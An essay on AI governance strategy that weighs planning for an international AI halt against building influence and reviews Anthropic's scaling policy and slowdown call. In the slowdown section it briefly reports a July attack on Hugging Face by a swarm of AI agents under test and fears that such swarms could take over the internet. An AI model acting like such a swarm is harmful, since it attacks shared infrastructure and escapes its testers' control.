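The halt will last only if a government tempted to cheat expects others to respond in time, so the plan needs enforcement. Governments can't respond to cheating that they don't know about, so inspectors need a way to verify what AI chips are doing. Inspectors can only check chips that they can find, so governments need to know where the chips are. Finally, no government will list its data centres or admit inspectors unless its leaders want the halt, so all of this requires political will. Barnett and Scher's questions fit under these four preconditions,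 and some suggest work that could start now:

| Precondition | Questions to answer | Work that could start now |
|---|---|---|
| Political will | What will decision-makers object to? What evidence would persuade them? | Harmless demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities |
| Knowledge of where chips are | How many AI chips could governments not locate quickly? Is a country's declared list complete? | A survey of the largest data centres |
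| Verification | How can inspectors tell forbidden work from permitted work? | Prototype monitoring tools |
| Enforcement | How quickly could a cheat succeed? How should others respond? | Estimates of how long secret projects would take |

Barnett and Scher consider political will the hardest to obtain. They expect some objections to be legitimate and to require changes to the plan. They also note that the same evidence of danger convinces some people and not others, so a researcher should find out what a particular group of officials would find persuasive before building a demonstration for them. Other questions are more practical, such as whether the law would allow an American president to halt AI development tomorrow. A lawyer could begin answering that today, and the answer would be useful well before any president needed it.

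To locate the chips, governments must first decide which ones matter. If only very large training runs are dangerous, inspectors can concentrate on a small number of large data centres. If someone can make an existing model dangerous with a little extra training, inspectors have to track far more hardware. Some AI chips may sit inside sensitive military facilities, where no government wants foreign inspectors. A treaty might need to require countries to keep AI chips out of such facilities, which would be much easier to arrange before they build them.

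Verification methods depend on how much access inspectors have. When a country allows very little, inspectors might monitor a data centre's electricity use, or insist on limiting the connections between chips so that they can't work together on a large training run. A government overseeing companies at home could ask for more, such as software that examines the code and classifies what each customer is doing. The funder should therefore specify which situation its verification grant is for, since a tool that needs access to a company's code may be useless to an inspector in a rival country.

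Working backwards is most useful to the engineers when it is applied to enforcement, because they can work out how good their tools have to be. *Breakout time* is how long a country would need to succeed if it decided to break the agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would need twelve months to build a secret data centre and train a dangerous system there. If other governments would take two months to confirm their suspicions and five months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have to notice the project within five months of its start. If better algorithms cut the breakout time to eight months, inspectors would have one month. A tool that takes six months to detect cheating reliably would be too slow in both cases, and its developers might never find out without this calculation.

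The plan also needs dates, as Geurs and van Wee would insist. Suppose the halt has to begin within six years. Engineers need three years to develop inspection methods and another year to test them with both governments. Diplomats then need two years to negotiate, and the inspectorate needs a year to hire and train its staff. That adds up to seven years, which is a year too long. If diplomats negotiate while the engineers are still developing the methods, it takes five. Barnett and Scher suggest also saving time by starting with a pause of months or a few years under cruder controls, and using it to build what a longer moratorium needs. They also ask which parts of the system need a long time to prepare and which could be ready at short notice. A funder should probably pay for the slow parts first, even if the quick ones matter just as much.

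The plan also needs people who are able to carry it out. Barnett and Scher mark the questions that suit governments or AI developers better than outside researchers. They think the question of how to respond to a suspected violation suits government, because most of the relevant expertise is there. An official with access to intelligence and diplomatic channels could write a better paper on it than a think tank could. For this part of the plan, the funder's fellowship grant might do more than its verification grant.

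### Finding the bottleneck

A list of preconditions does not tell the funder where to spend money first. To simplify, suppose the halt requires three steps, with invented chances of success. Governments locate the relevant chips (0.9), inspectors can verify what the chips are doing (0.8), and the major powers agree to a halt and enforce it (0.3). If all three are necessary and independent, the plan's chance of success is

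$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216.$$

Now suppose the funder could add 0.1 to the chance of any one step:

| Step improved | New chance for that step | New chance for the plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.024 |
| Verification | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.027 |
| Agreement and enforcement | 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.072 |

The gain is always 0.1 multiplied by the other two steps' chances of success. Improving the weakest step helps most because the improvement is less likely to be wasted by a failure at another step. Here the weakest steps are agreement and enforcement, and improving them is worth three times as much as improving the search for chips.

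The bottleneck isn't necessarily the best place for the funder to spend its money, because the table assumes that the same money buys the same improvement everywhere, which is rarely true. A grant that would add 0.1 to the chance of verification might add only 0.01 to the chance that the major powers agree, since governments have many other reasons for agreeing or refusing. The grant would then raise the plan's chance of success by 0.027 if spent on verification and by 0.0072 if spent on agreement. The funder needs to estimate both how much a step matters and how much its money could improve the chance of that step. People often estimate only the first, and then put a lot of effort into a problem they have no means of solving.

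Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, which is doubtful here. Governments may be more willing to sign if they know inspectors can catch cheats. Suppose the chance of agreement is 0.35 if verification works and 0.1 if it doesn't. With a 0.8 chance that verification works, the overall chance of agreement is still 0.3 ($0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.1$). But the plan needs both verification and agreement, so its chance rises to $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.252$. Raising the chance that verification works by 0.1 now adds about 0.032 to the plan's chance, because it also makes agreement more likely.

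Dependence can matter far more than this. With the same three chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the plan's overall chance of success could be anything from zero to 0.3. It would be 0.3 if the other two steps always succeeded when the powers agreed, and zero if at least one of them always failed when the powers agreed. A planner can account for dependence by estimating each step's chance assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying those estimates gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent.

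The calculation also changes if there is another way to succeed. Suppose that when the halt plan fails, something else has a 50 percent chance of preventing catastrophe. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then $0.216 + 0.784 \times 0.5 = 0.608$. Raising the chance of agreement by 0.1 increases this to 0.644. The gain of 0.036 is half what it was without this alternative, because some of the futures that the improvement rescues would have turned out well anyway. An alternative can also exist for a single step. If inspectors had a second verification method with a 50 percent chance of working when the first failed, that step's chance of success would rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

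Long chains are especially easy to misjudge, as the seven conditions for an American superintelligence project showed. Forgetting a step can also make a plan look more likely to succeed than it is. If the halt depended on a fourth condition with a 50 percent chance, such as chip-making countries outside the agreement choosing to cooperate, the plan's chance of success would fall from 0.216 to 0.108.

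Critics can make the opposite mistake. They can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a pessimistic probability, especially if they forget that early success can make later steps easier. The calculation is most useful for finding which estimate matters most. If the chance of agreement were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the plan's chance of success would fall to 0.072, so the funder would learn more from talking to diplomats than from refining its estimate for locating chips.

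### Goals that might do harm

The bottleneck calculation assumes that strengthening one step does no damage elsewhere, which may not be true of several goals in AI governance. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for terrorists or rival states to steal a dangerous model, but Barnett and Scher ask whether some security could be harmful because it stops countries from seeing what each other's AI projects are doing. A state that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the rival's project is more threatening than it is.

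Another example is concentrating AI development in the United States. This might make a halt easier because one government could stop a larger share of the dangerous work. But subsidising American AI, one way to concentrate development there, could also speed up the development that the halt is supposed to prevent. Barnett and Scher want researchers to look for ways to centralise development without increasing the danger much. They also wonder whether denying developers chips would push them to find more efficient algorithms, which would make the remaining chips more dangerous.

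In cases like these a funder should estimate the chance of harm as well as the chance of success. Suppose achieving a goal has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 4. On average it lowers the risk by only 0.2 points ($0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 4$), and a small change in the estimates would make it harmful on average. If research could first show whether the goal would raise or lower the risk, the funder would pursue it only when it helped, and the average reduction would rise to 1.8 points. It makes sense to do that research before hiring a large team to pursue the goal, unless the delay would leave too little time to achieve it.

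Asking experts is a natural way to check for such mistakes, and the 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, was designed to help. The 107 respondents judged the 53 intermediate goals and also estimated the risk from AI and when transformative AI would arrive, so analysts could check whether people who disagreed about a goal also disagreed about the underlying facts.

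The survey's public announcement does not include how far the experts agreed. Rethink Priorities at first approved each reader of the detailed results individually. It later opened them to anyone with the link, partly because it had changed its mind about the risks and benefits, but readers must still follow a policy on sharing them. A funder can therefore consult the results when making its own decisions, but nobody can cite the public announcement as evidence that experts support a particular goal.

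The results would need careful handling in any case. Rethink Priorities invited people it believed were knowledgeable about *longtermist* AI governance, which concerns AI's effects on the long-term future. People in a small field read the same papers and often know each other, so they may agree because they share an outlook. Fewer than half of those invited replied. They answered in October and November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November, so experts who favoured a goal then may have changed their minds as governments and the public began paying attention to AI. A funder who wants expert opinion on a goal today would learn more by asking a few people from different backgrounds how the goal could backfire than by relying on a four-year-old average.

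### When the plan's assumptions fail

All of these calculations depend on assumptions, and some will turn out to be wrong. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* to deal with this. The planner looks for the assumptions the plan can't do without and asks which could fail within the period the plan covers. For each of these, the planner looks for *shaping actions*, which would help make the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which would prepare for it proving false.

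*A practical guide to long-term planning* gives a stricter account, in which the plan must still work if any of its critical assumptions is wrong. That is a good standard for a flood barrier but probably too demanding for a treaty, because no halt agreement works if the major powers refuse to sign it. The planner can still make refusal less likely and decide in advance what to do if it happens.

For example, a halt enforced by monitoring chips assumes that dangerous AI development will continue to need large numbers of specialised chips. To help keep this true, governments could restrict the publication of better algorithms, as MIRI proposes, and discourage research that lets developers spread a training run over many small sites. As a hedge, they could also prepare controls that don't depend on chips. Barnett and Scher think researchers have neglected these, and suggest studying how governments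 persuaded former Soviet scientists not to work on nuclear weapons. The equivalent for AI would be to offer leading researchers good jobs doing something safer, which might still do some good after counting chips had stopped being useful.

Barnett and Scher suggest that a halt could instead start in one country. If the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause its own projects first and use its lead to negotiate with others. Pausing first would also show that it took the danger seriously. If the lead turned out to be small, China would have to pause at the same time. American officials could protect the lead, though that might encourage a race, and could also prepare for a simultaneous pause from the beginning. Preparing for a simultaneous pause looks like the better choice, since it would be useful whatever the size of the lead.

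The assumption most likely to fail over decades is that governments will keep supporting the agreement. Barnett and Scher say that a halt would have to withstand changes in domestic politics better than the Iran nuclear deal did. The United States joined that deal in 2015 and left it in 2018, after a change of president. British climate policy started with much broader support, and the Climate Change Act passed with only five votes against it, but Evans reports that the Conservatives and Reform UK have both promised to abandon the 2050 target. That broad support lasted less than twenty years, and a moratorium on AI might have to last longer.

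A plan can also stay in force after its assumptions stop being true, which may do more damage because nobody notices. Britain set its first five carbon budgets as steps towards its old goal of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050. It left them unchanged when it adopted net zero in 2019, and only the sixth and seventh budgets reflect the new goal. Britain could therefore meet its current budget, still be behind schedule for net zero, and have to cut emissions sharply when the sixth budget begins in 2033. A treaty that capped the size of training runs could fail in the same way if better algorithms made runs below the cap dangerous while inspectors kept reporting perfect compliance.

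Organisations make this more likely because people who have spent years on a goal have good reasons to keep believing in it. A team the funder hired to develop inspection methods will know more than anyone about inspection, but may be the last to conclude that there will be no treaty. It helps to record the plan's main assumptions at the start, along with signposts that would show if one were failing, and to have someone outside the team check them.

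Some planners expect to revise their plans. The Environment Agency's plan for managing flood risk in the Thames Estuary runs to 2100, well past the usual limit of about thirty years. It can cover such a long period because it keeps options open and adapts as the level of risk changes, which requires continual monitoring. AI governance planners have a further difficulty, because they may not yet know which kind of danger to monitor. They can prepare hedges only for the failures they have thought of. For the rest, they will depend on having capable people in positions where they can change the plan.

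## Working forwards by gaining influence

Working forwards means putting capable people into positions of influence before anyone knows what they will need to do there. Allan Dafoe made the fullest argument for this in 2020, when he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility first, published a year later, relies on similar reasoning.

### Research as preparation for later decisions

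In Dafoe's *asset-decision model*, research first produces assets, which later help a general, a diplomat, a chief executive or a head of state make an important decision well. An asset might be a technical solution, but also a trusted adviser, an expert's reputation, or agreement among officials that a danger is real.

Under what Dafoe calls the *product model*, a funder pays for the answer to a specific question. This suits vaccine research, where most of the value lies in a usable vaccine. Under his *field-building model*, the funder pays mainly for how the work benefits researchers and their field. Researchers become more competent, gain authority, meet people from other disciplines, and train and select newcomers. Dafoe guesses that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He guesses that the product accounts for a larger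 share of the value in technical AI safety research, but still less than half.

Nobody has measured these shares, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The field-building model is also convenient for the director of a research centre, since it implies that a paper can be worth funding even if no decision-maker ever uses it. Dafoe points out an opposite bias, which is that researchers applying for grants have a reason to exaggerate how useful their findings will be. A funder could test part of the field-building model by checking how many of the researchers it supported are advising people with power over AI five years after the grant.

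Researchers gain skill and authority by doing good research, so they can't build a reputation without the findings. Dafoe therefore thinks most of them should still concentrate on the findings. He compares this to public funding of basic science, where governments award grants on scientific merit but justify the spending partly by the trained people and new companies that result.

His doubts about plans come from thinking about how countries might jointly control dangerous AI research, especially for military use. The right agreement would depend on which governments were involved, what they feared, and which parts of AI development anyone could control. He predicts that any plan written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, though people learn from trying to write one. If he is right, the best result of working backwards from a halt agreement might be a group of engineers and lawyers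 who understand inspection, even if nobody signs the treaty they had in mind. For the same reason, he wanted the field to have a broad range of expertise.

The argument weakens as a decision gets closer. Dafoe accepts that the product model fits better once a problem is clear and urgent and needs a written solution, such as a constitution for a new institution.

### Preparing for crunch time

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants, and he blames three bottlenecks. Very few people shared its concern for the long-term future (he estimated a few thousand worldwide), and fewer still had the right skills. Open Philanthropy could have paid other people to pursue particular goals, but it didn't know which goals would help. It also found it hard to commission research into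 that question, because researchers who don't start from the long-term perspective tend to approach it differently.

Building credibility helps with more than one of these problems because it produces knowledge as well as skilled people. Someone who has worked in a ministry, for example, knows what officials can and can't do. Muehlhauser advises most people who want to research the field's goals to work first in government or a leading AI company, and ideally both. Working forwards can therefore help people gain strategic clarity as well as cope without it.

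He suggested preparing for a possible "AI crunch time", a period in which people make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. He guessed that if it comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between 2 and 15 years. He gave no argument for these figures and warned that many of the most important decisions might come earlier.

Events since 2021 fit the early end of his range. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks AI systems are increasingly helping to build their own successors. This looks like the start of a crunch time, but the 35-year range is so wide that events could hardly have contradicted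 it yet.

The value of building influence first depends heavily on timing. Someone who joined a government in 2021 and needed ten years to reach a senior post would get there in 2031. If crunch time began in 2025 and lasts five years, they will miss it, but if it lasts fifteen, they will have nine years to be useful. Someone starting the same career in 2026 would reach that post in 2036, with only four years left even in the longer case. People starting now should probably prefer posts where they can affect something within two or three years, and treat later seniority as a bonus.

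Muehlhauser also guessed that the decisions would be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps some chip companies. These categories look sound, but his examples of AI companies were Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Alberto's September 2026 commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who had spent five years earning the trust of Amazon executives would have chosen the right kind of institution but would still have limited influence over the main decisions.

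### Five forms of influence

People who follow this advice have to choose what kind of influence to build. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Form | How people gain it | How long it takes | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Government service, sometimes starting with a fellowship | Months to enter, often a decade to reach a senior post | Draft rules, brief leaders, negotiate |
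| Expertise | Research or technical work that others come to rely on | Several years | Tell decision-makers what is feasible and catch their mistakes |
| Company position | Joining or founding an AI developer | Months to join, years to lead | Change how the company trains, tests and releases its systems |
| Public support | Campaigning, journalism, organising | Years, or days after a shocking event | Make it costly for politicians to ignore an issue |
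| Money | Earning it or persuading donors | Varies widely | Hire people and pay for research or campaigns |

Money is the easiest of these to redirect, but Open Philanthropy's difficulties show that money alone achieves little. Officials take years to gain experience, so a donor can't pay to produce an experienced one in the year a treaty comes up for negotiation.

Holding office gives more direct control than public support does, but an official can lose it suddenly. An adviser to a minister may deal with only three or four people, and an election can remove all of them. Public support is harder for one hostile government to destroy, but a large movement may persuade politicians to do something about AI without having much say in what they do.

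People can also trade one form of influence for another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, and Alberto credits him with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Coxon gave up his position at the company for public attention, which he could do only once. Whether that was a good trade depends on what he could have changed by staying, which outsiders can't easily judge.

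### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dafoe's best example of prepared experts comes from the nuclear negotiations of 1945 and 1946. The American government needed a proposal for controlling atomic energy internationally. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, gave the task to a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. In less than two months the panel wrote a report proposing that an international authority own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material.

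Dafoe considers this the most serious plan for international control of the period. He thinks nobody would have produced it without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Both men had the knowledge and connections before the government asked for a plan. Earlier speculation also helped. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need some form of global control to avoid an arms race.

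The experts had much less power over what happened to their work. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped the report. He also encouraged the mistaken belief that the American monopoly would last a long time. Few officials could contradict him because he controlled the information about weapons and uranium supplies. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations. In Dafoe's account, Baruch distorted the plan and argued for it badly. The Soviet Union did not accept it.

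Dafoe concludes that the field needs experts in many subjects who can adapt quickly and are trusted by the people making the decisions. The case supports him on speed and adaptability. It is weaker evidence that such experts can change the outcome, since Stalin might have rejected the original report too. Spying, the dispute over Eastern Europe and American public opinion also affected the negotiations, and no panel of scientists controlled any of these. A group preparing for an AI treaty should therefore consider who will present its plan as well as who will write it.

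### How the method goes wrong

An institution can change its members faster than they can influence it. A fellow who wants a permanent job soon learns which proposals annoy senior colleagues, and may stop making them without deciding to. At an AI company, owning valuable shares adds to the pressure. One warning sign is that the fellow can't name anything they argued for in the past year that their employer disliked. Before taking the job, the fellow can write down what would make them object or resign, and give a copy to a friend who will ask about it every year. Savings also help, because a person who can't afford to leave has little bargaining power.

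Outsiders may also see the effort as a bid for power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. His examples include raising large sums, placing people in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI when awarding jobs and grants. Almost everyone who wants to get something done seeks some power, but Ngo thinks this community does so more than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels great urgency, and focuses on elites.

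People outside the community can't verify its motives, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain from it. Ngo thinks this is sensible because people invent good-sounding reasons for wanting power. He attributes several kinds of backlash to this habit, including attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial news coverage and a movement in favour of open-source AI. He expects struggles over AI to get harder as more people realise that control over it is worth having, since some of them will be extremely good at winning.

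Ngo suggests putting more effort into work that the public can recognise as legitimate, such as informing people about AI or designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also suggests caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because the danger will become obvious to competent people in time. Above all, he warns people against believing that it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome. Someone who believes this will try to control everybody who might spoil the plan, and when those people resist, even more control will seem necessary.

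Officials asking who pays a fellow before asking what the fellow thinks would be the warning sign for the funder's fellowships. The funder can reduce suspicion by publishing its selection criteria and its fellows' placements, and by choosing people with a range of views about AI, but this might not prevent political opposition. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay argued that it badly underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid in the United States once voters care about an issue. If the reviewer is right, even an open and modest safety movement will make enemies in one party. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, acknowledges that AI companies seek power too, but says people already expect it of them.

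Someone can also avoid all these problems and reach a senior post with no policies to propose. A simple check is to imagine a minister offering ten minutes tomorrow to hear one proposal that the department could carry out this year. A fellow who can't answer needs to spend less time networking and more time on policy. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote model legislation and discussed it with congressional staff so that Congress would have something to use after a crisis. Fellows can keep a few draft proposals of their own and revise them every year.

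The last common failure is to keep building influence and never use it. There is a reason to wait every year, such as an approaching promotion or an election. Waiting is easy to justify because using influence usually has an immediate downside, while the harm from holding it back is invisible. The warning sign is that people keep postponing the date for acting. It helps to decide in advance which events would justify taking a risk, such as a bill that would pass or fail by a few votes.

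### Research or advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, accused the field of waiting too long. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe (2025) estimated that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. His estimate came from a count of job titles on public websites, which found about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. He believes the main obstacle to safety is that AI developers profit from releasing systems early while other people bear most of the risk. He thinks people already understand this problem, so fixing it requires political effort more than further study.

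He also argued that researchers help by making advocates more effective, so the value of each researcher depends on how many advocates there are to help. A surveyor is useful to a thousand builders but almost useless to two. This is often true, but not always. A space mission has a handful of astronauts and thousands of people supporting them, because the astronauts can achieve nothing until the support is very good. The right ratio depends on whether advocates are short of time or short of proposals that work.

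In reply to Muehlhauser's uncertainty, Green-Lowe noted that by 2023 Muehlhauser himself had listed some policies that he tentatively thought would help. Green-Lowe thought that even "tentative" was too weak by 2025. His own proposals were modest. A developer would have to check with at least one other party, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He estimated that his group's policies would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion.

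The calculation shows that the cost of compliance hardly matters if the policies reduce the risk at all, but it can't show that they do. A 0.1 percent chance that the same law *causes* a billion deaths would cancel the whole benefit. Green-Lowe therefore has to rely on his other arguments, which are that an outside check on a release is very unlikely to make the release more dangerous and that moderate rules won't drive companies abroad. These arguments are fairly convincing for audits, but they would be much less convincing for a policy such as concentrating AI development in one country, where it is still unclear whether the policy would raise or lower the risk.

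Advocacy might also do harm by turning AI safety into a partisan cause. One commenter on the essay said this had already happened, because advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration and Republicans then opposed whatever it had adopted. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker, because the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the new administration's position. He recommends insisting on sponsors from both parties, hiring from both, and giving advocates about four hours of training in avoiding partisan language.

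An early defeat might also make later attempts harder. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the policy writer Anton Leicht warned that politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe answered that silence would have looked worse, since people would ask why anyone so worried had proposed nothing. California has since passed a narrower law, SB 53, and New York has passed the RAISE Act. The defeat clearly didn't prevent later legislation, though the first attempt may not have helped it pass.

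Green-Lowe had a stake in the dispute, because most of the large AI safety donors had refused to fund his group and it was running out of money. His point about timing still seems right. He argues that waiting used to be a good response to a confusing technology, because people would understand it better in a few years. If AI keeps accelerating, the next generation of systems will arrive before anyone has understood the current one, so waiting is unlikely to bring clarity.

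### Anthropic's bid for influence

AI companies are the largest test of working forwards. Some of their founders argued that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among the leaders. A careful company could study the most capable systems, set an example for its competitors and speak to governments with authority. But to keep this influence, it has to keep building more capable systems, which adds to the race it hopes to moderate. The strategy is worthwhile only if the restraint the company gets from others outweighs the competition it adds, and if it will use its influence even when doing so is expensive.

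Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes its strategy as a "middle way" between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic hoped to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and so push competitors to compete on safety too, in a "race to the top".

Anthropic's main instrument was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out stricter safeguards to introduce as its models became more capable. The company hoped the policy would discipline its staff and encourage competitors to copy it. It also expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Some later safeguards would be too much for any one company to implement alone, and Anthropic hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

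Amodei was pleased with the results at first. While Anthropic was still using its second level of safeguards, he said at a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event that other companies had followed within months and that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well".

Anthropic (2026) gave a more mixed assessment on 24 February, when it announced the third version of the policy. It said the policy had led it to develop better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and the same ideas had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the thresholds had not created the agreement Anthropic wanted. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests weren't good enough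 to show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

Anthropic has been fairly successful at spreading procedures but has done poorly at getting others to show restraint. Companies can publish a safety framework without slowing down, and Anthropic had the least influence when it asked others to give something up.

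The new version also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, under which it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a company which paused alone might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same argument to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

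Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against one careless competitor, which is when people most fear that companies will cut corners.

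Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first viewed it negatively but became more positive. They point out that the old promise always had an escape clause. By its second version, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. The new version also requires regular public reports on risk, including the risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

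Williams and Freund's concerns apply equally to the influence strategy. A pause would have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, because it would have required a sacrifice from the company, and it might have moved governments to act. A report that admits to high risk while the company carries on will attract much less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

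Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, stresses in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that readers could easily have thought it was binding. That misunderstanding hurts a company that depends on credibility. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

Zvi Mowshowitz had already drawn a harsher conclusion from an essay that Amodei published in January. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless. Anyone seeking influence should notice a weakness in this reasoning. If falling behind means losing influence, there is never a good time to use influence in a way that risks falling behind, so a company that sincerely intends to stop could keep racing until there is a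 catastrophe.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei did ask for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: the use of AI to build better AI, and a July attack on Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development, by a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Amodei feared a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment.

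He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether a company does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while restricting China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake them.

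Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit them too. Elon Musk supported the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto.

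Governments were less receptive at first. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper's response was predictable, since the plan calls for China's cooperation while aiming to keep China behind. It also fits Ngo's warning that people judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power.

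On a favourable reading, this is what the influence was for. Amodei got OpenAI to promise within days that it would admit embedded evaluators, something an academic could have proposed for years without success. His company was at the frontier, so he could speak with authority, and competitors could not dismiss him as someone who didn't understand the technology.

The timing makes it hard to give Amodei all the credit. Devor notes that the day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but feared competitors would not coordinate. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The Hugging Face attack was probably pushing both companies in the same direction. At most, Amodei helped solve the coordination problem by speaking first, which still has some value.

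Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit it very well. This matters even if Amodei's motives are good, because a sincere proposal from the leader would look much like a self-interested one.

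His plan asks for both government involvement and voluntary action, so Karpf's objection applies most strongly to the period before any law exists, when the companies decide how much to slow down. Anthropic's immediate commitment was to let evaluators in, a far smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Only seven months earlier, it had also given up its promise to pause, which could have shown competitors that it would accept a real loss.

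Amodei has since turned to legislation. An earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The essay proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. If legislators draft a bill that would make Anthropic lose its lead, the company's lobbying on that bill will be better evidence about the influence strategy than anything in the essays.

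## Choosing between the two, and combining them

The funder with one grant to give can pay for verification research now, acting on its best guess about what will make AI safe, or pay for fellowships to build influence and act later. A small model with invented figures makes it easier to see what the choice depends on.

### A model of direct work and influence

Suppose the funder's best guess at the right pathway has a 40 percent chance of being correct. Direct work on that pathway gains 1 unit of safety if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the work loses 0.25, because it uses up goodwill or gets in the way of something better. On average, direct work is worth

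$$0.4 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.25.$$

Influence produces no safety at first, but it doubles what the funder's allies can do later. It survives until they need it with probability $s$. By then they know the right pathway with probability $q$. Otherwise they fall back on the original best guess, which is still worth 0.25 per unit of effort. Building influence is therefore worth

$$2s\,(q + 0.25(1-q)).$$

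| | Small chance of learning ($q = 0.1$) | Even chance of learning ($q = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence probably lost ($s = 0.2$) | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Even chance it survives ($s = 0.5$) | 0.325 | 0.625 |

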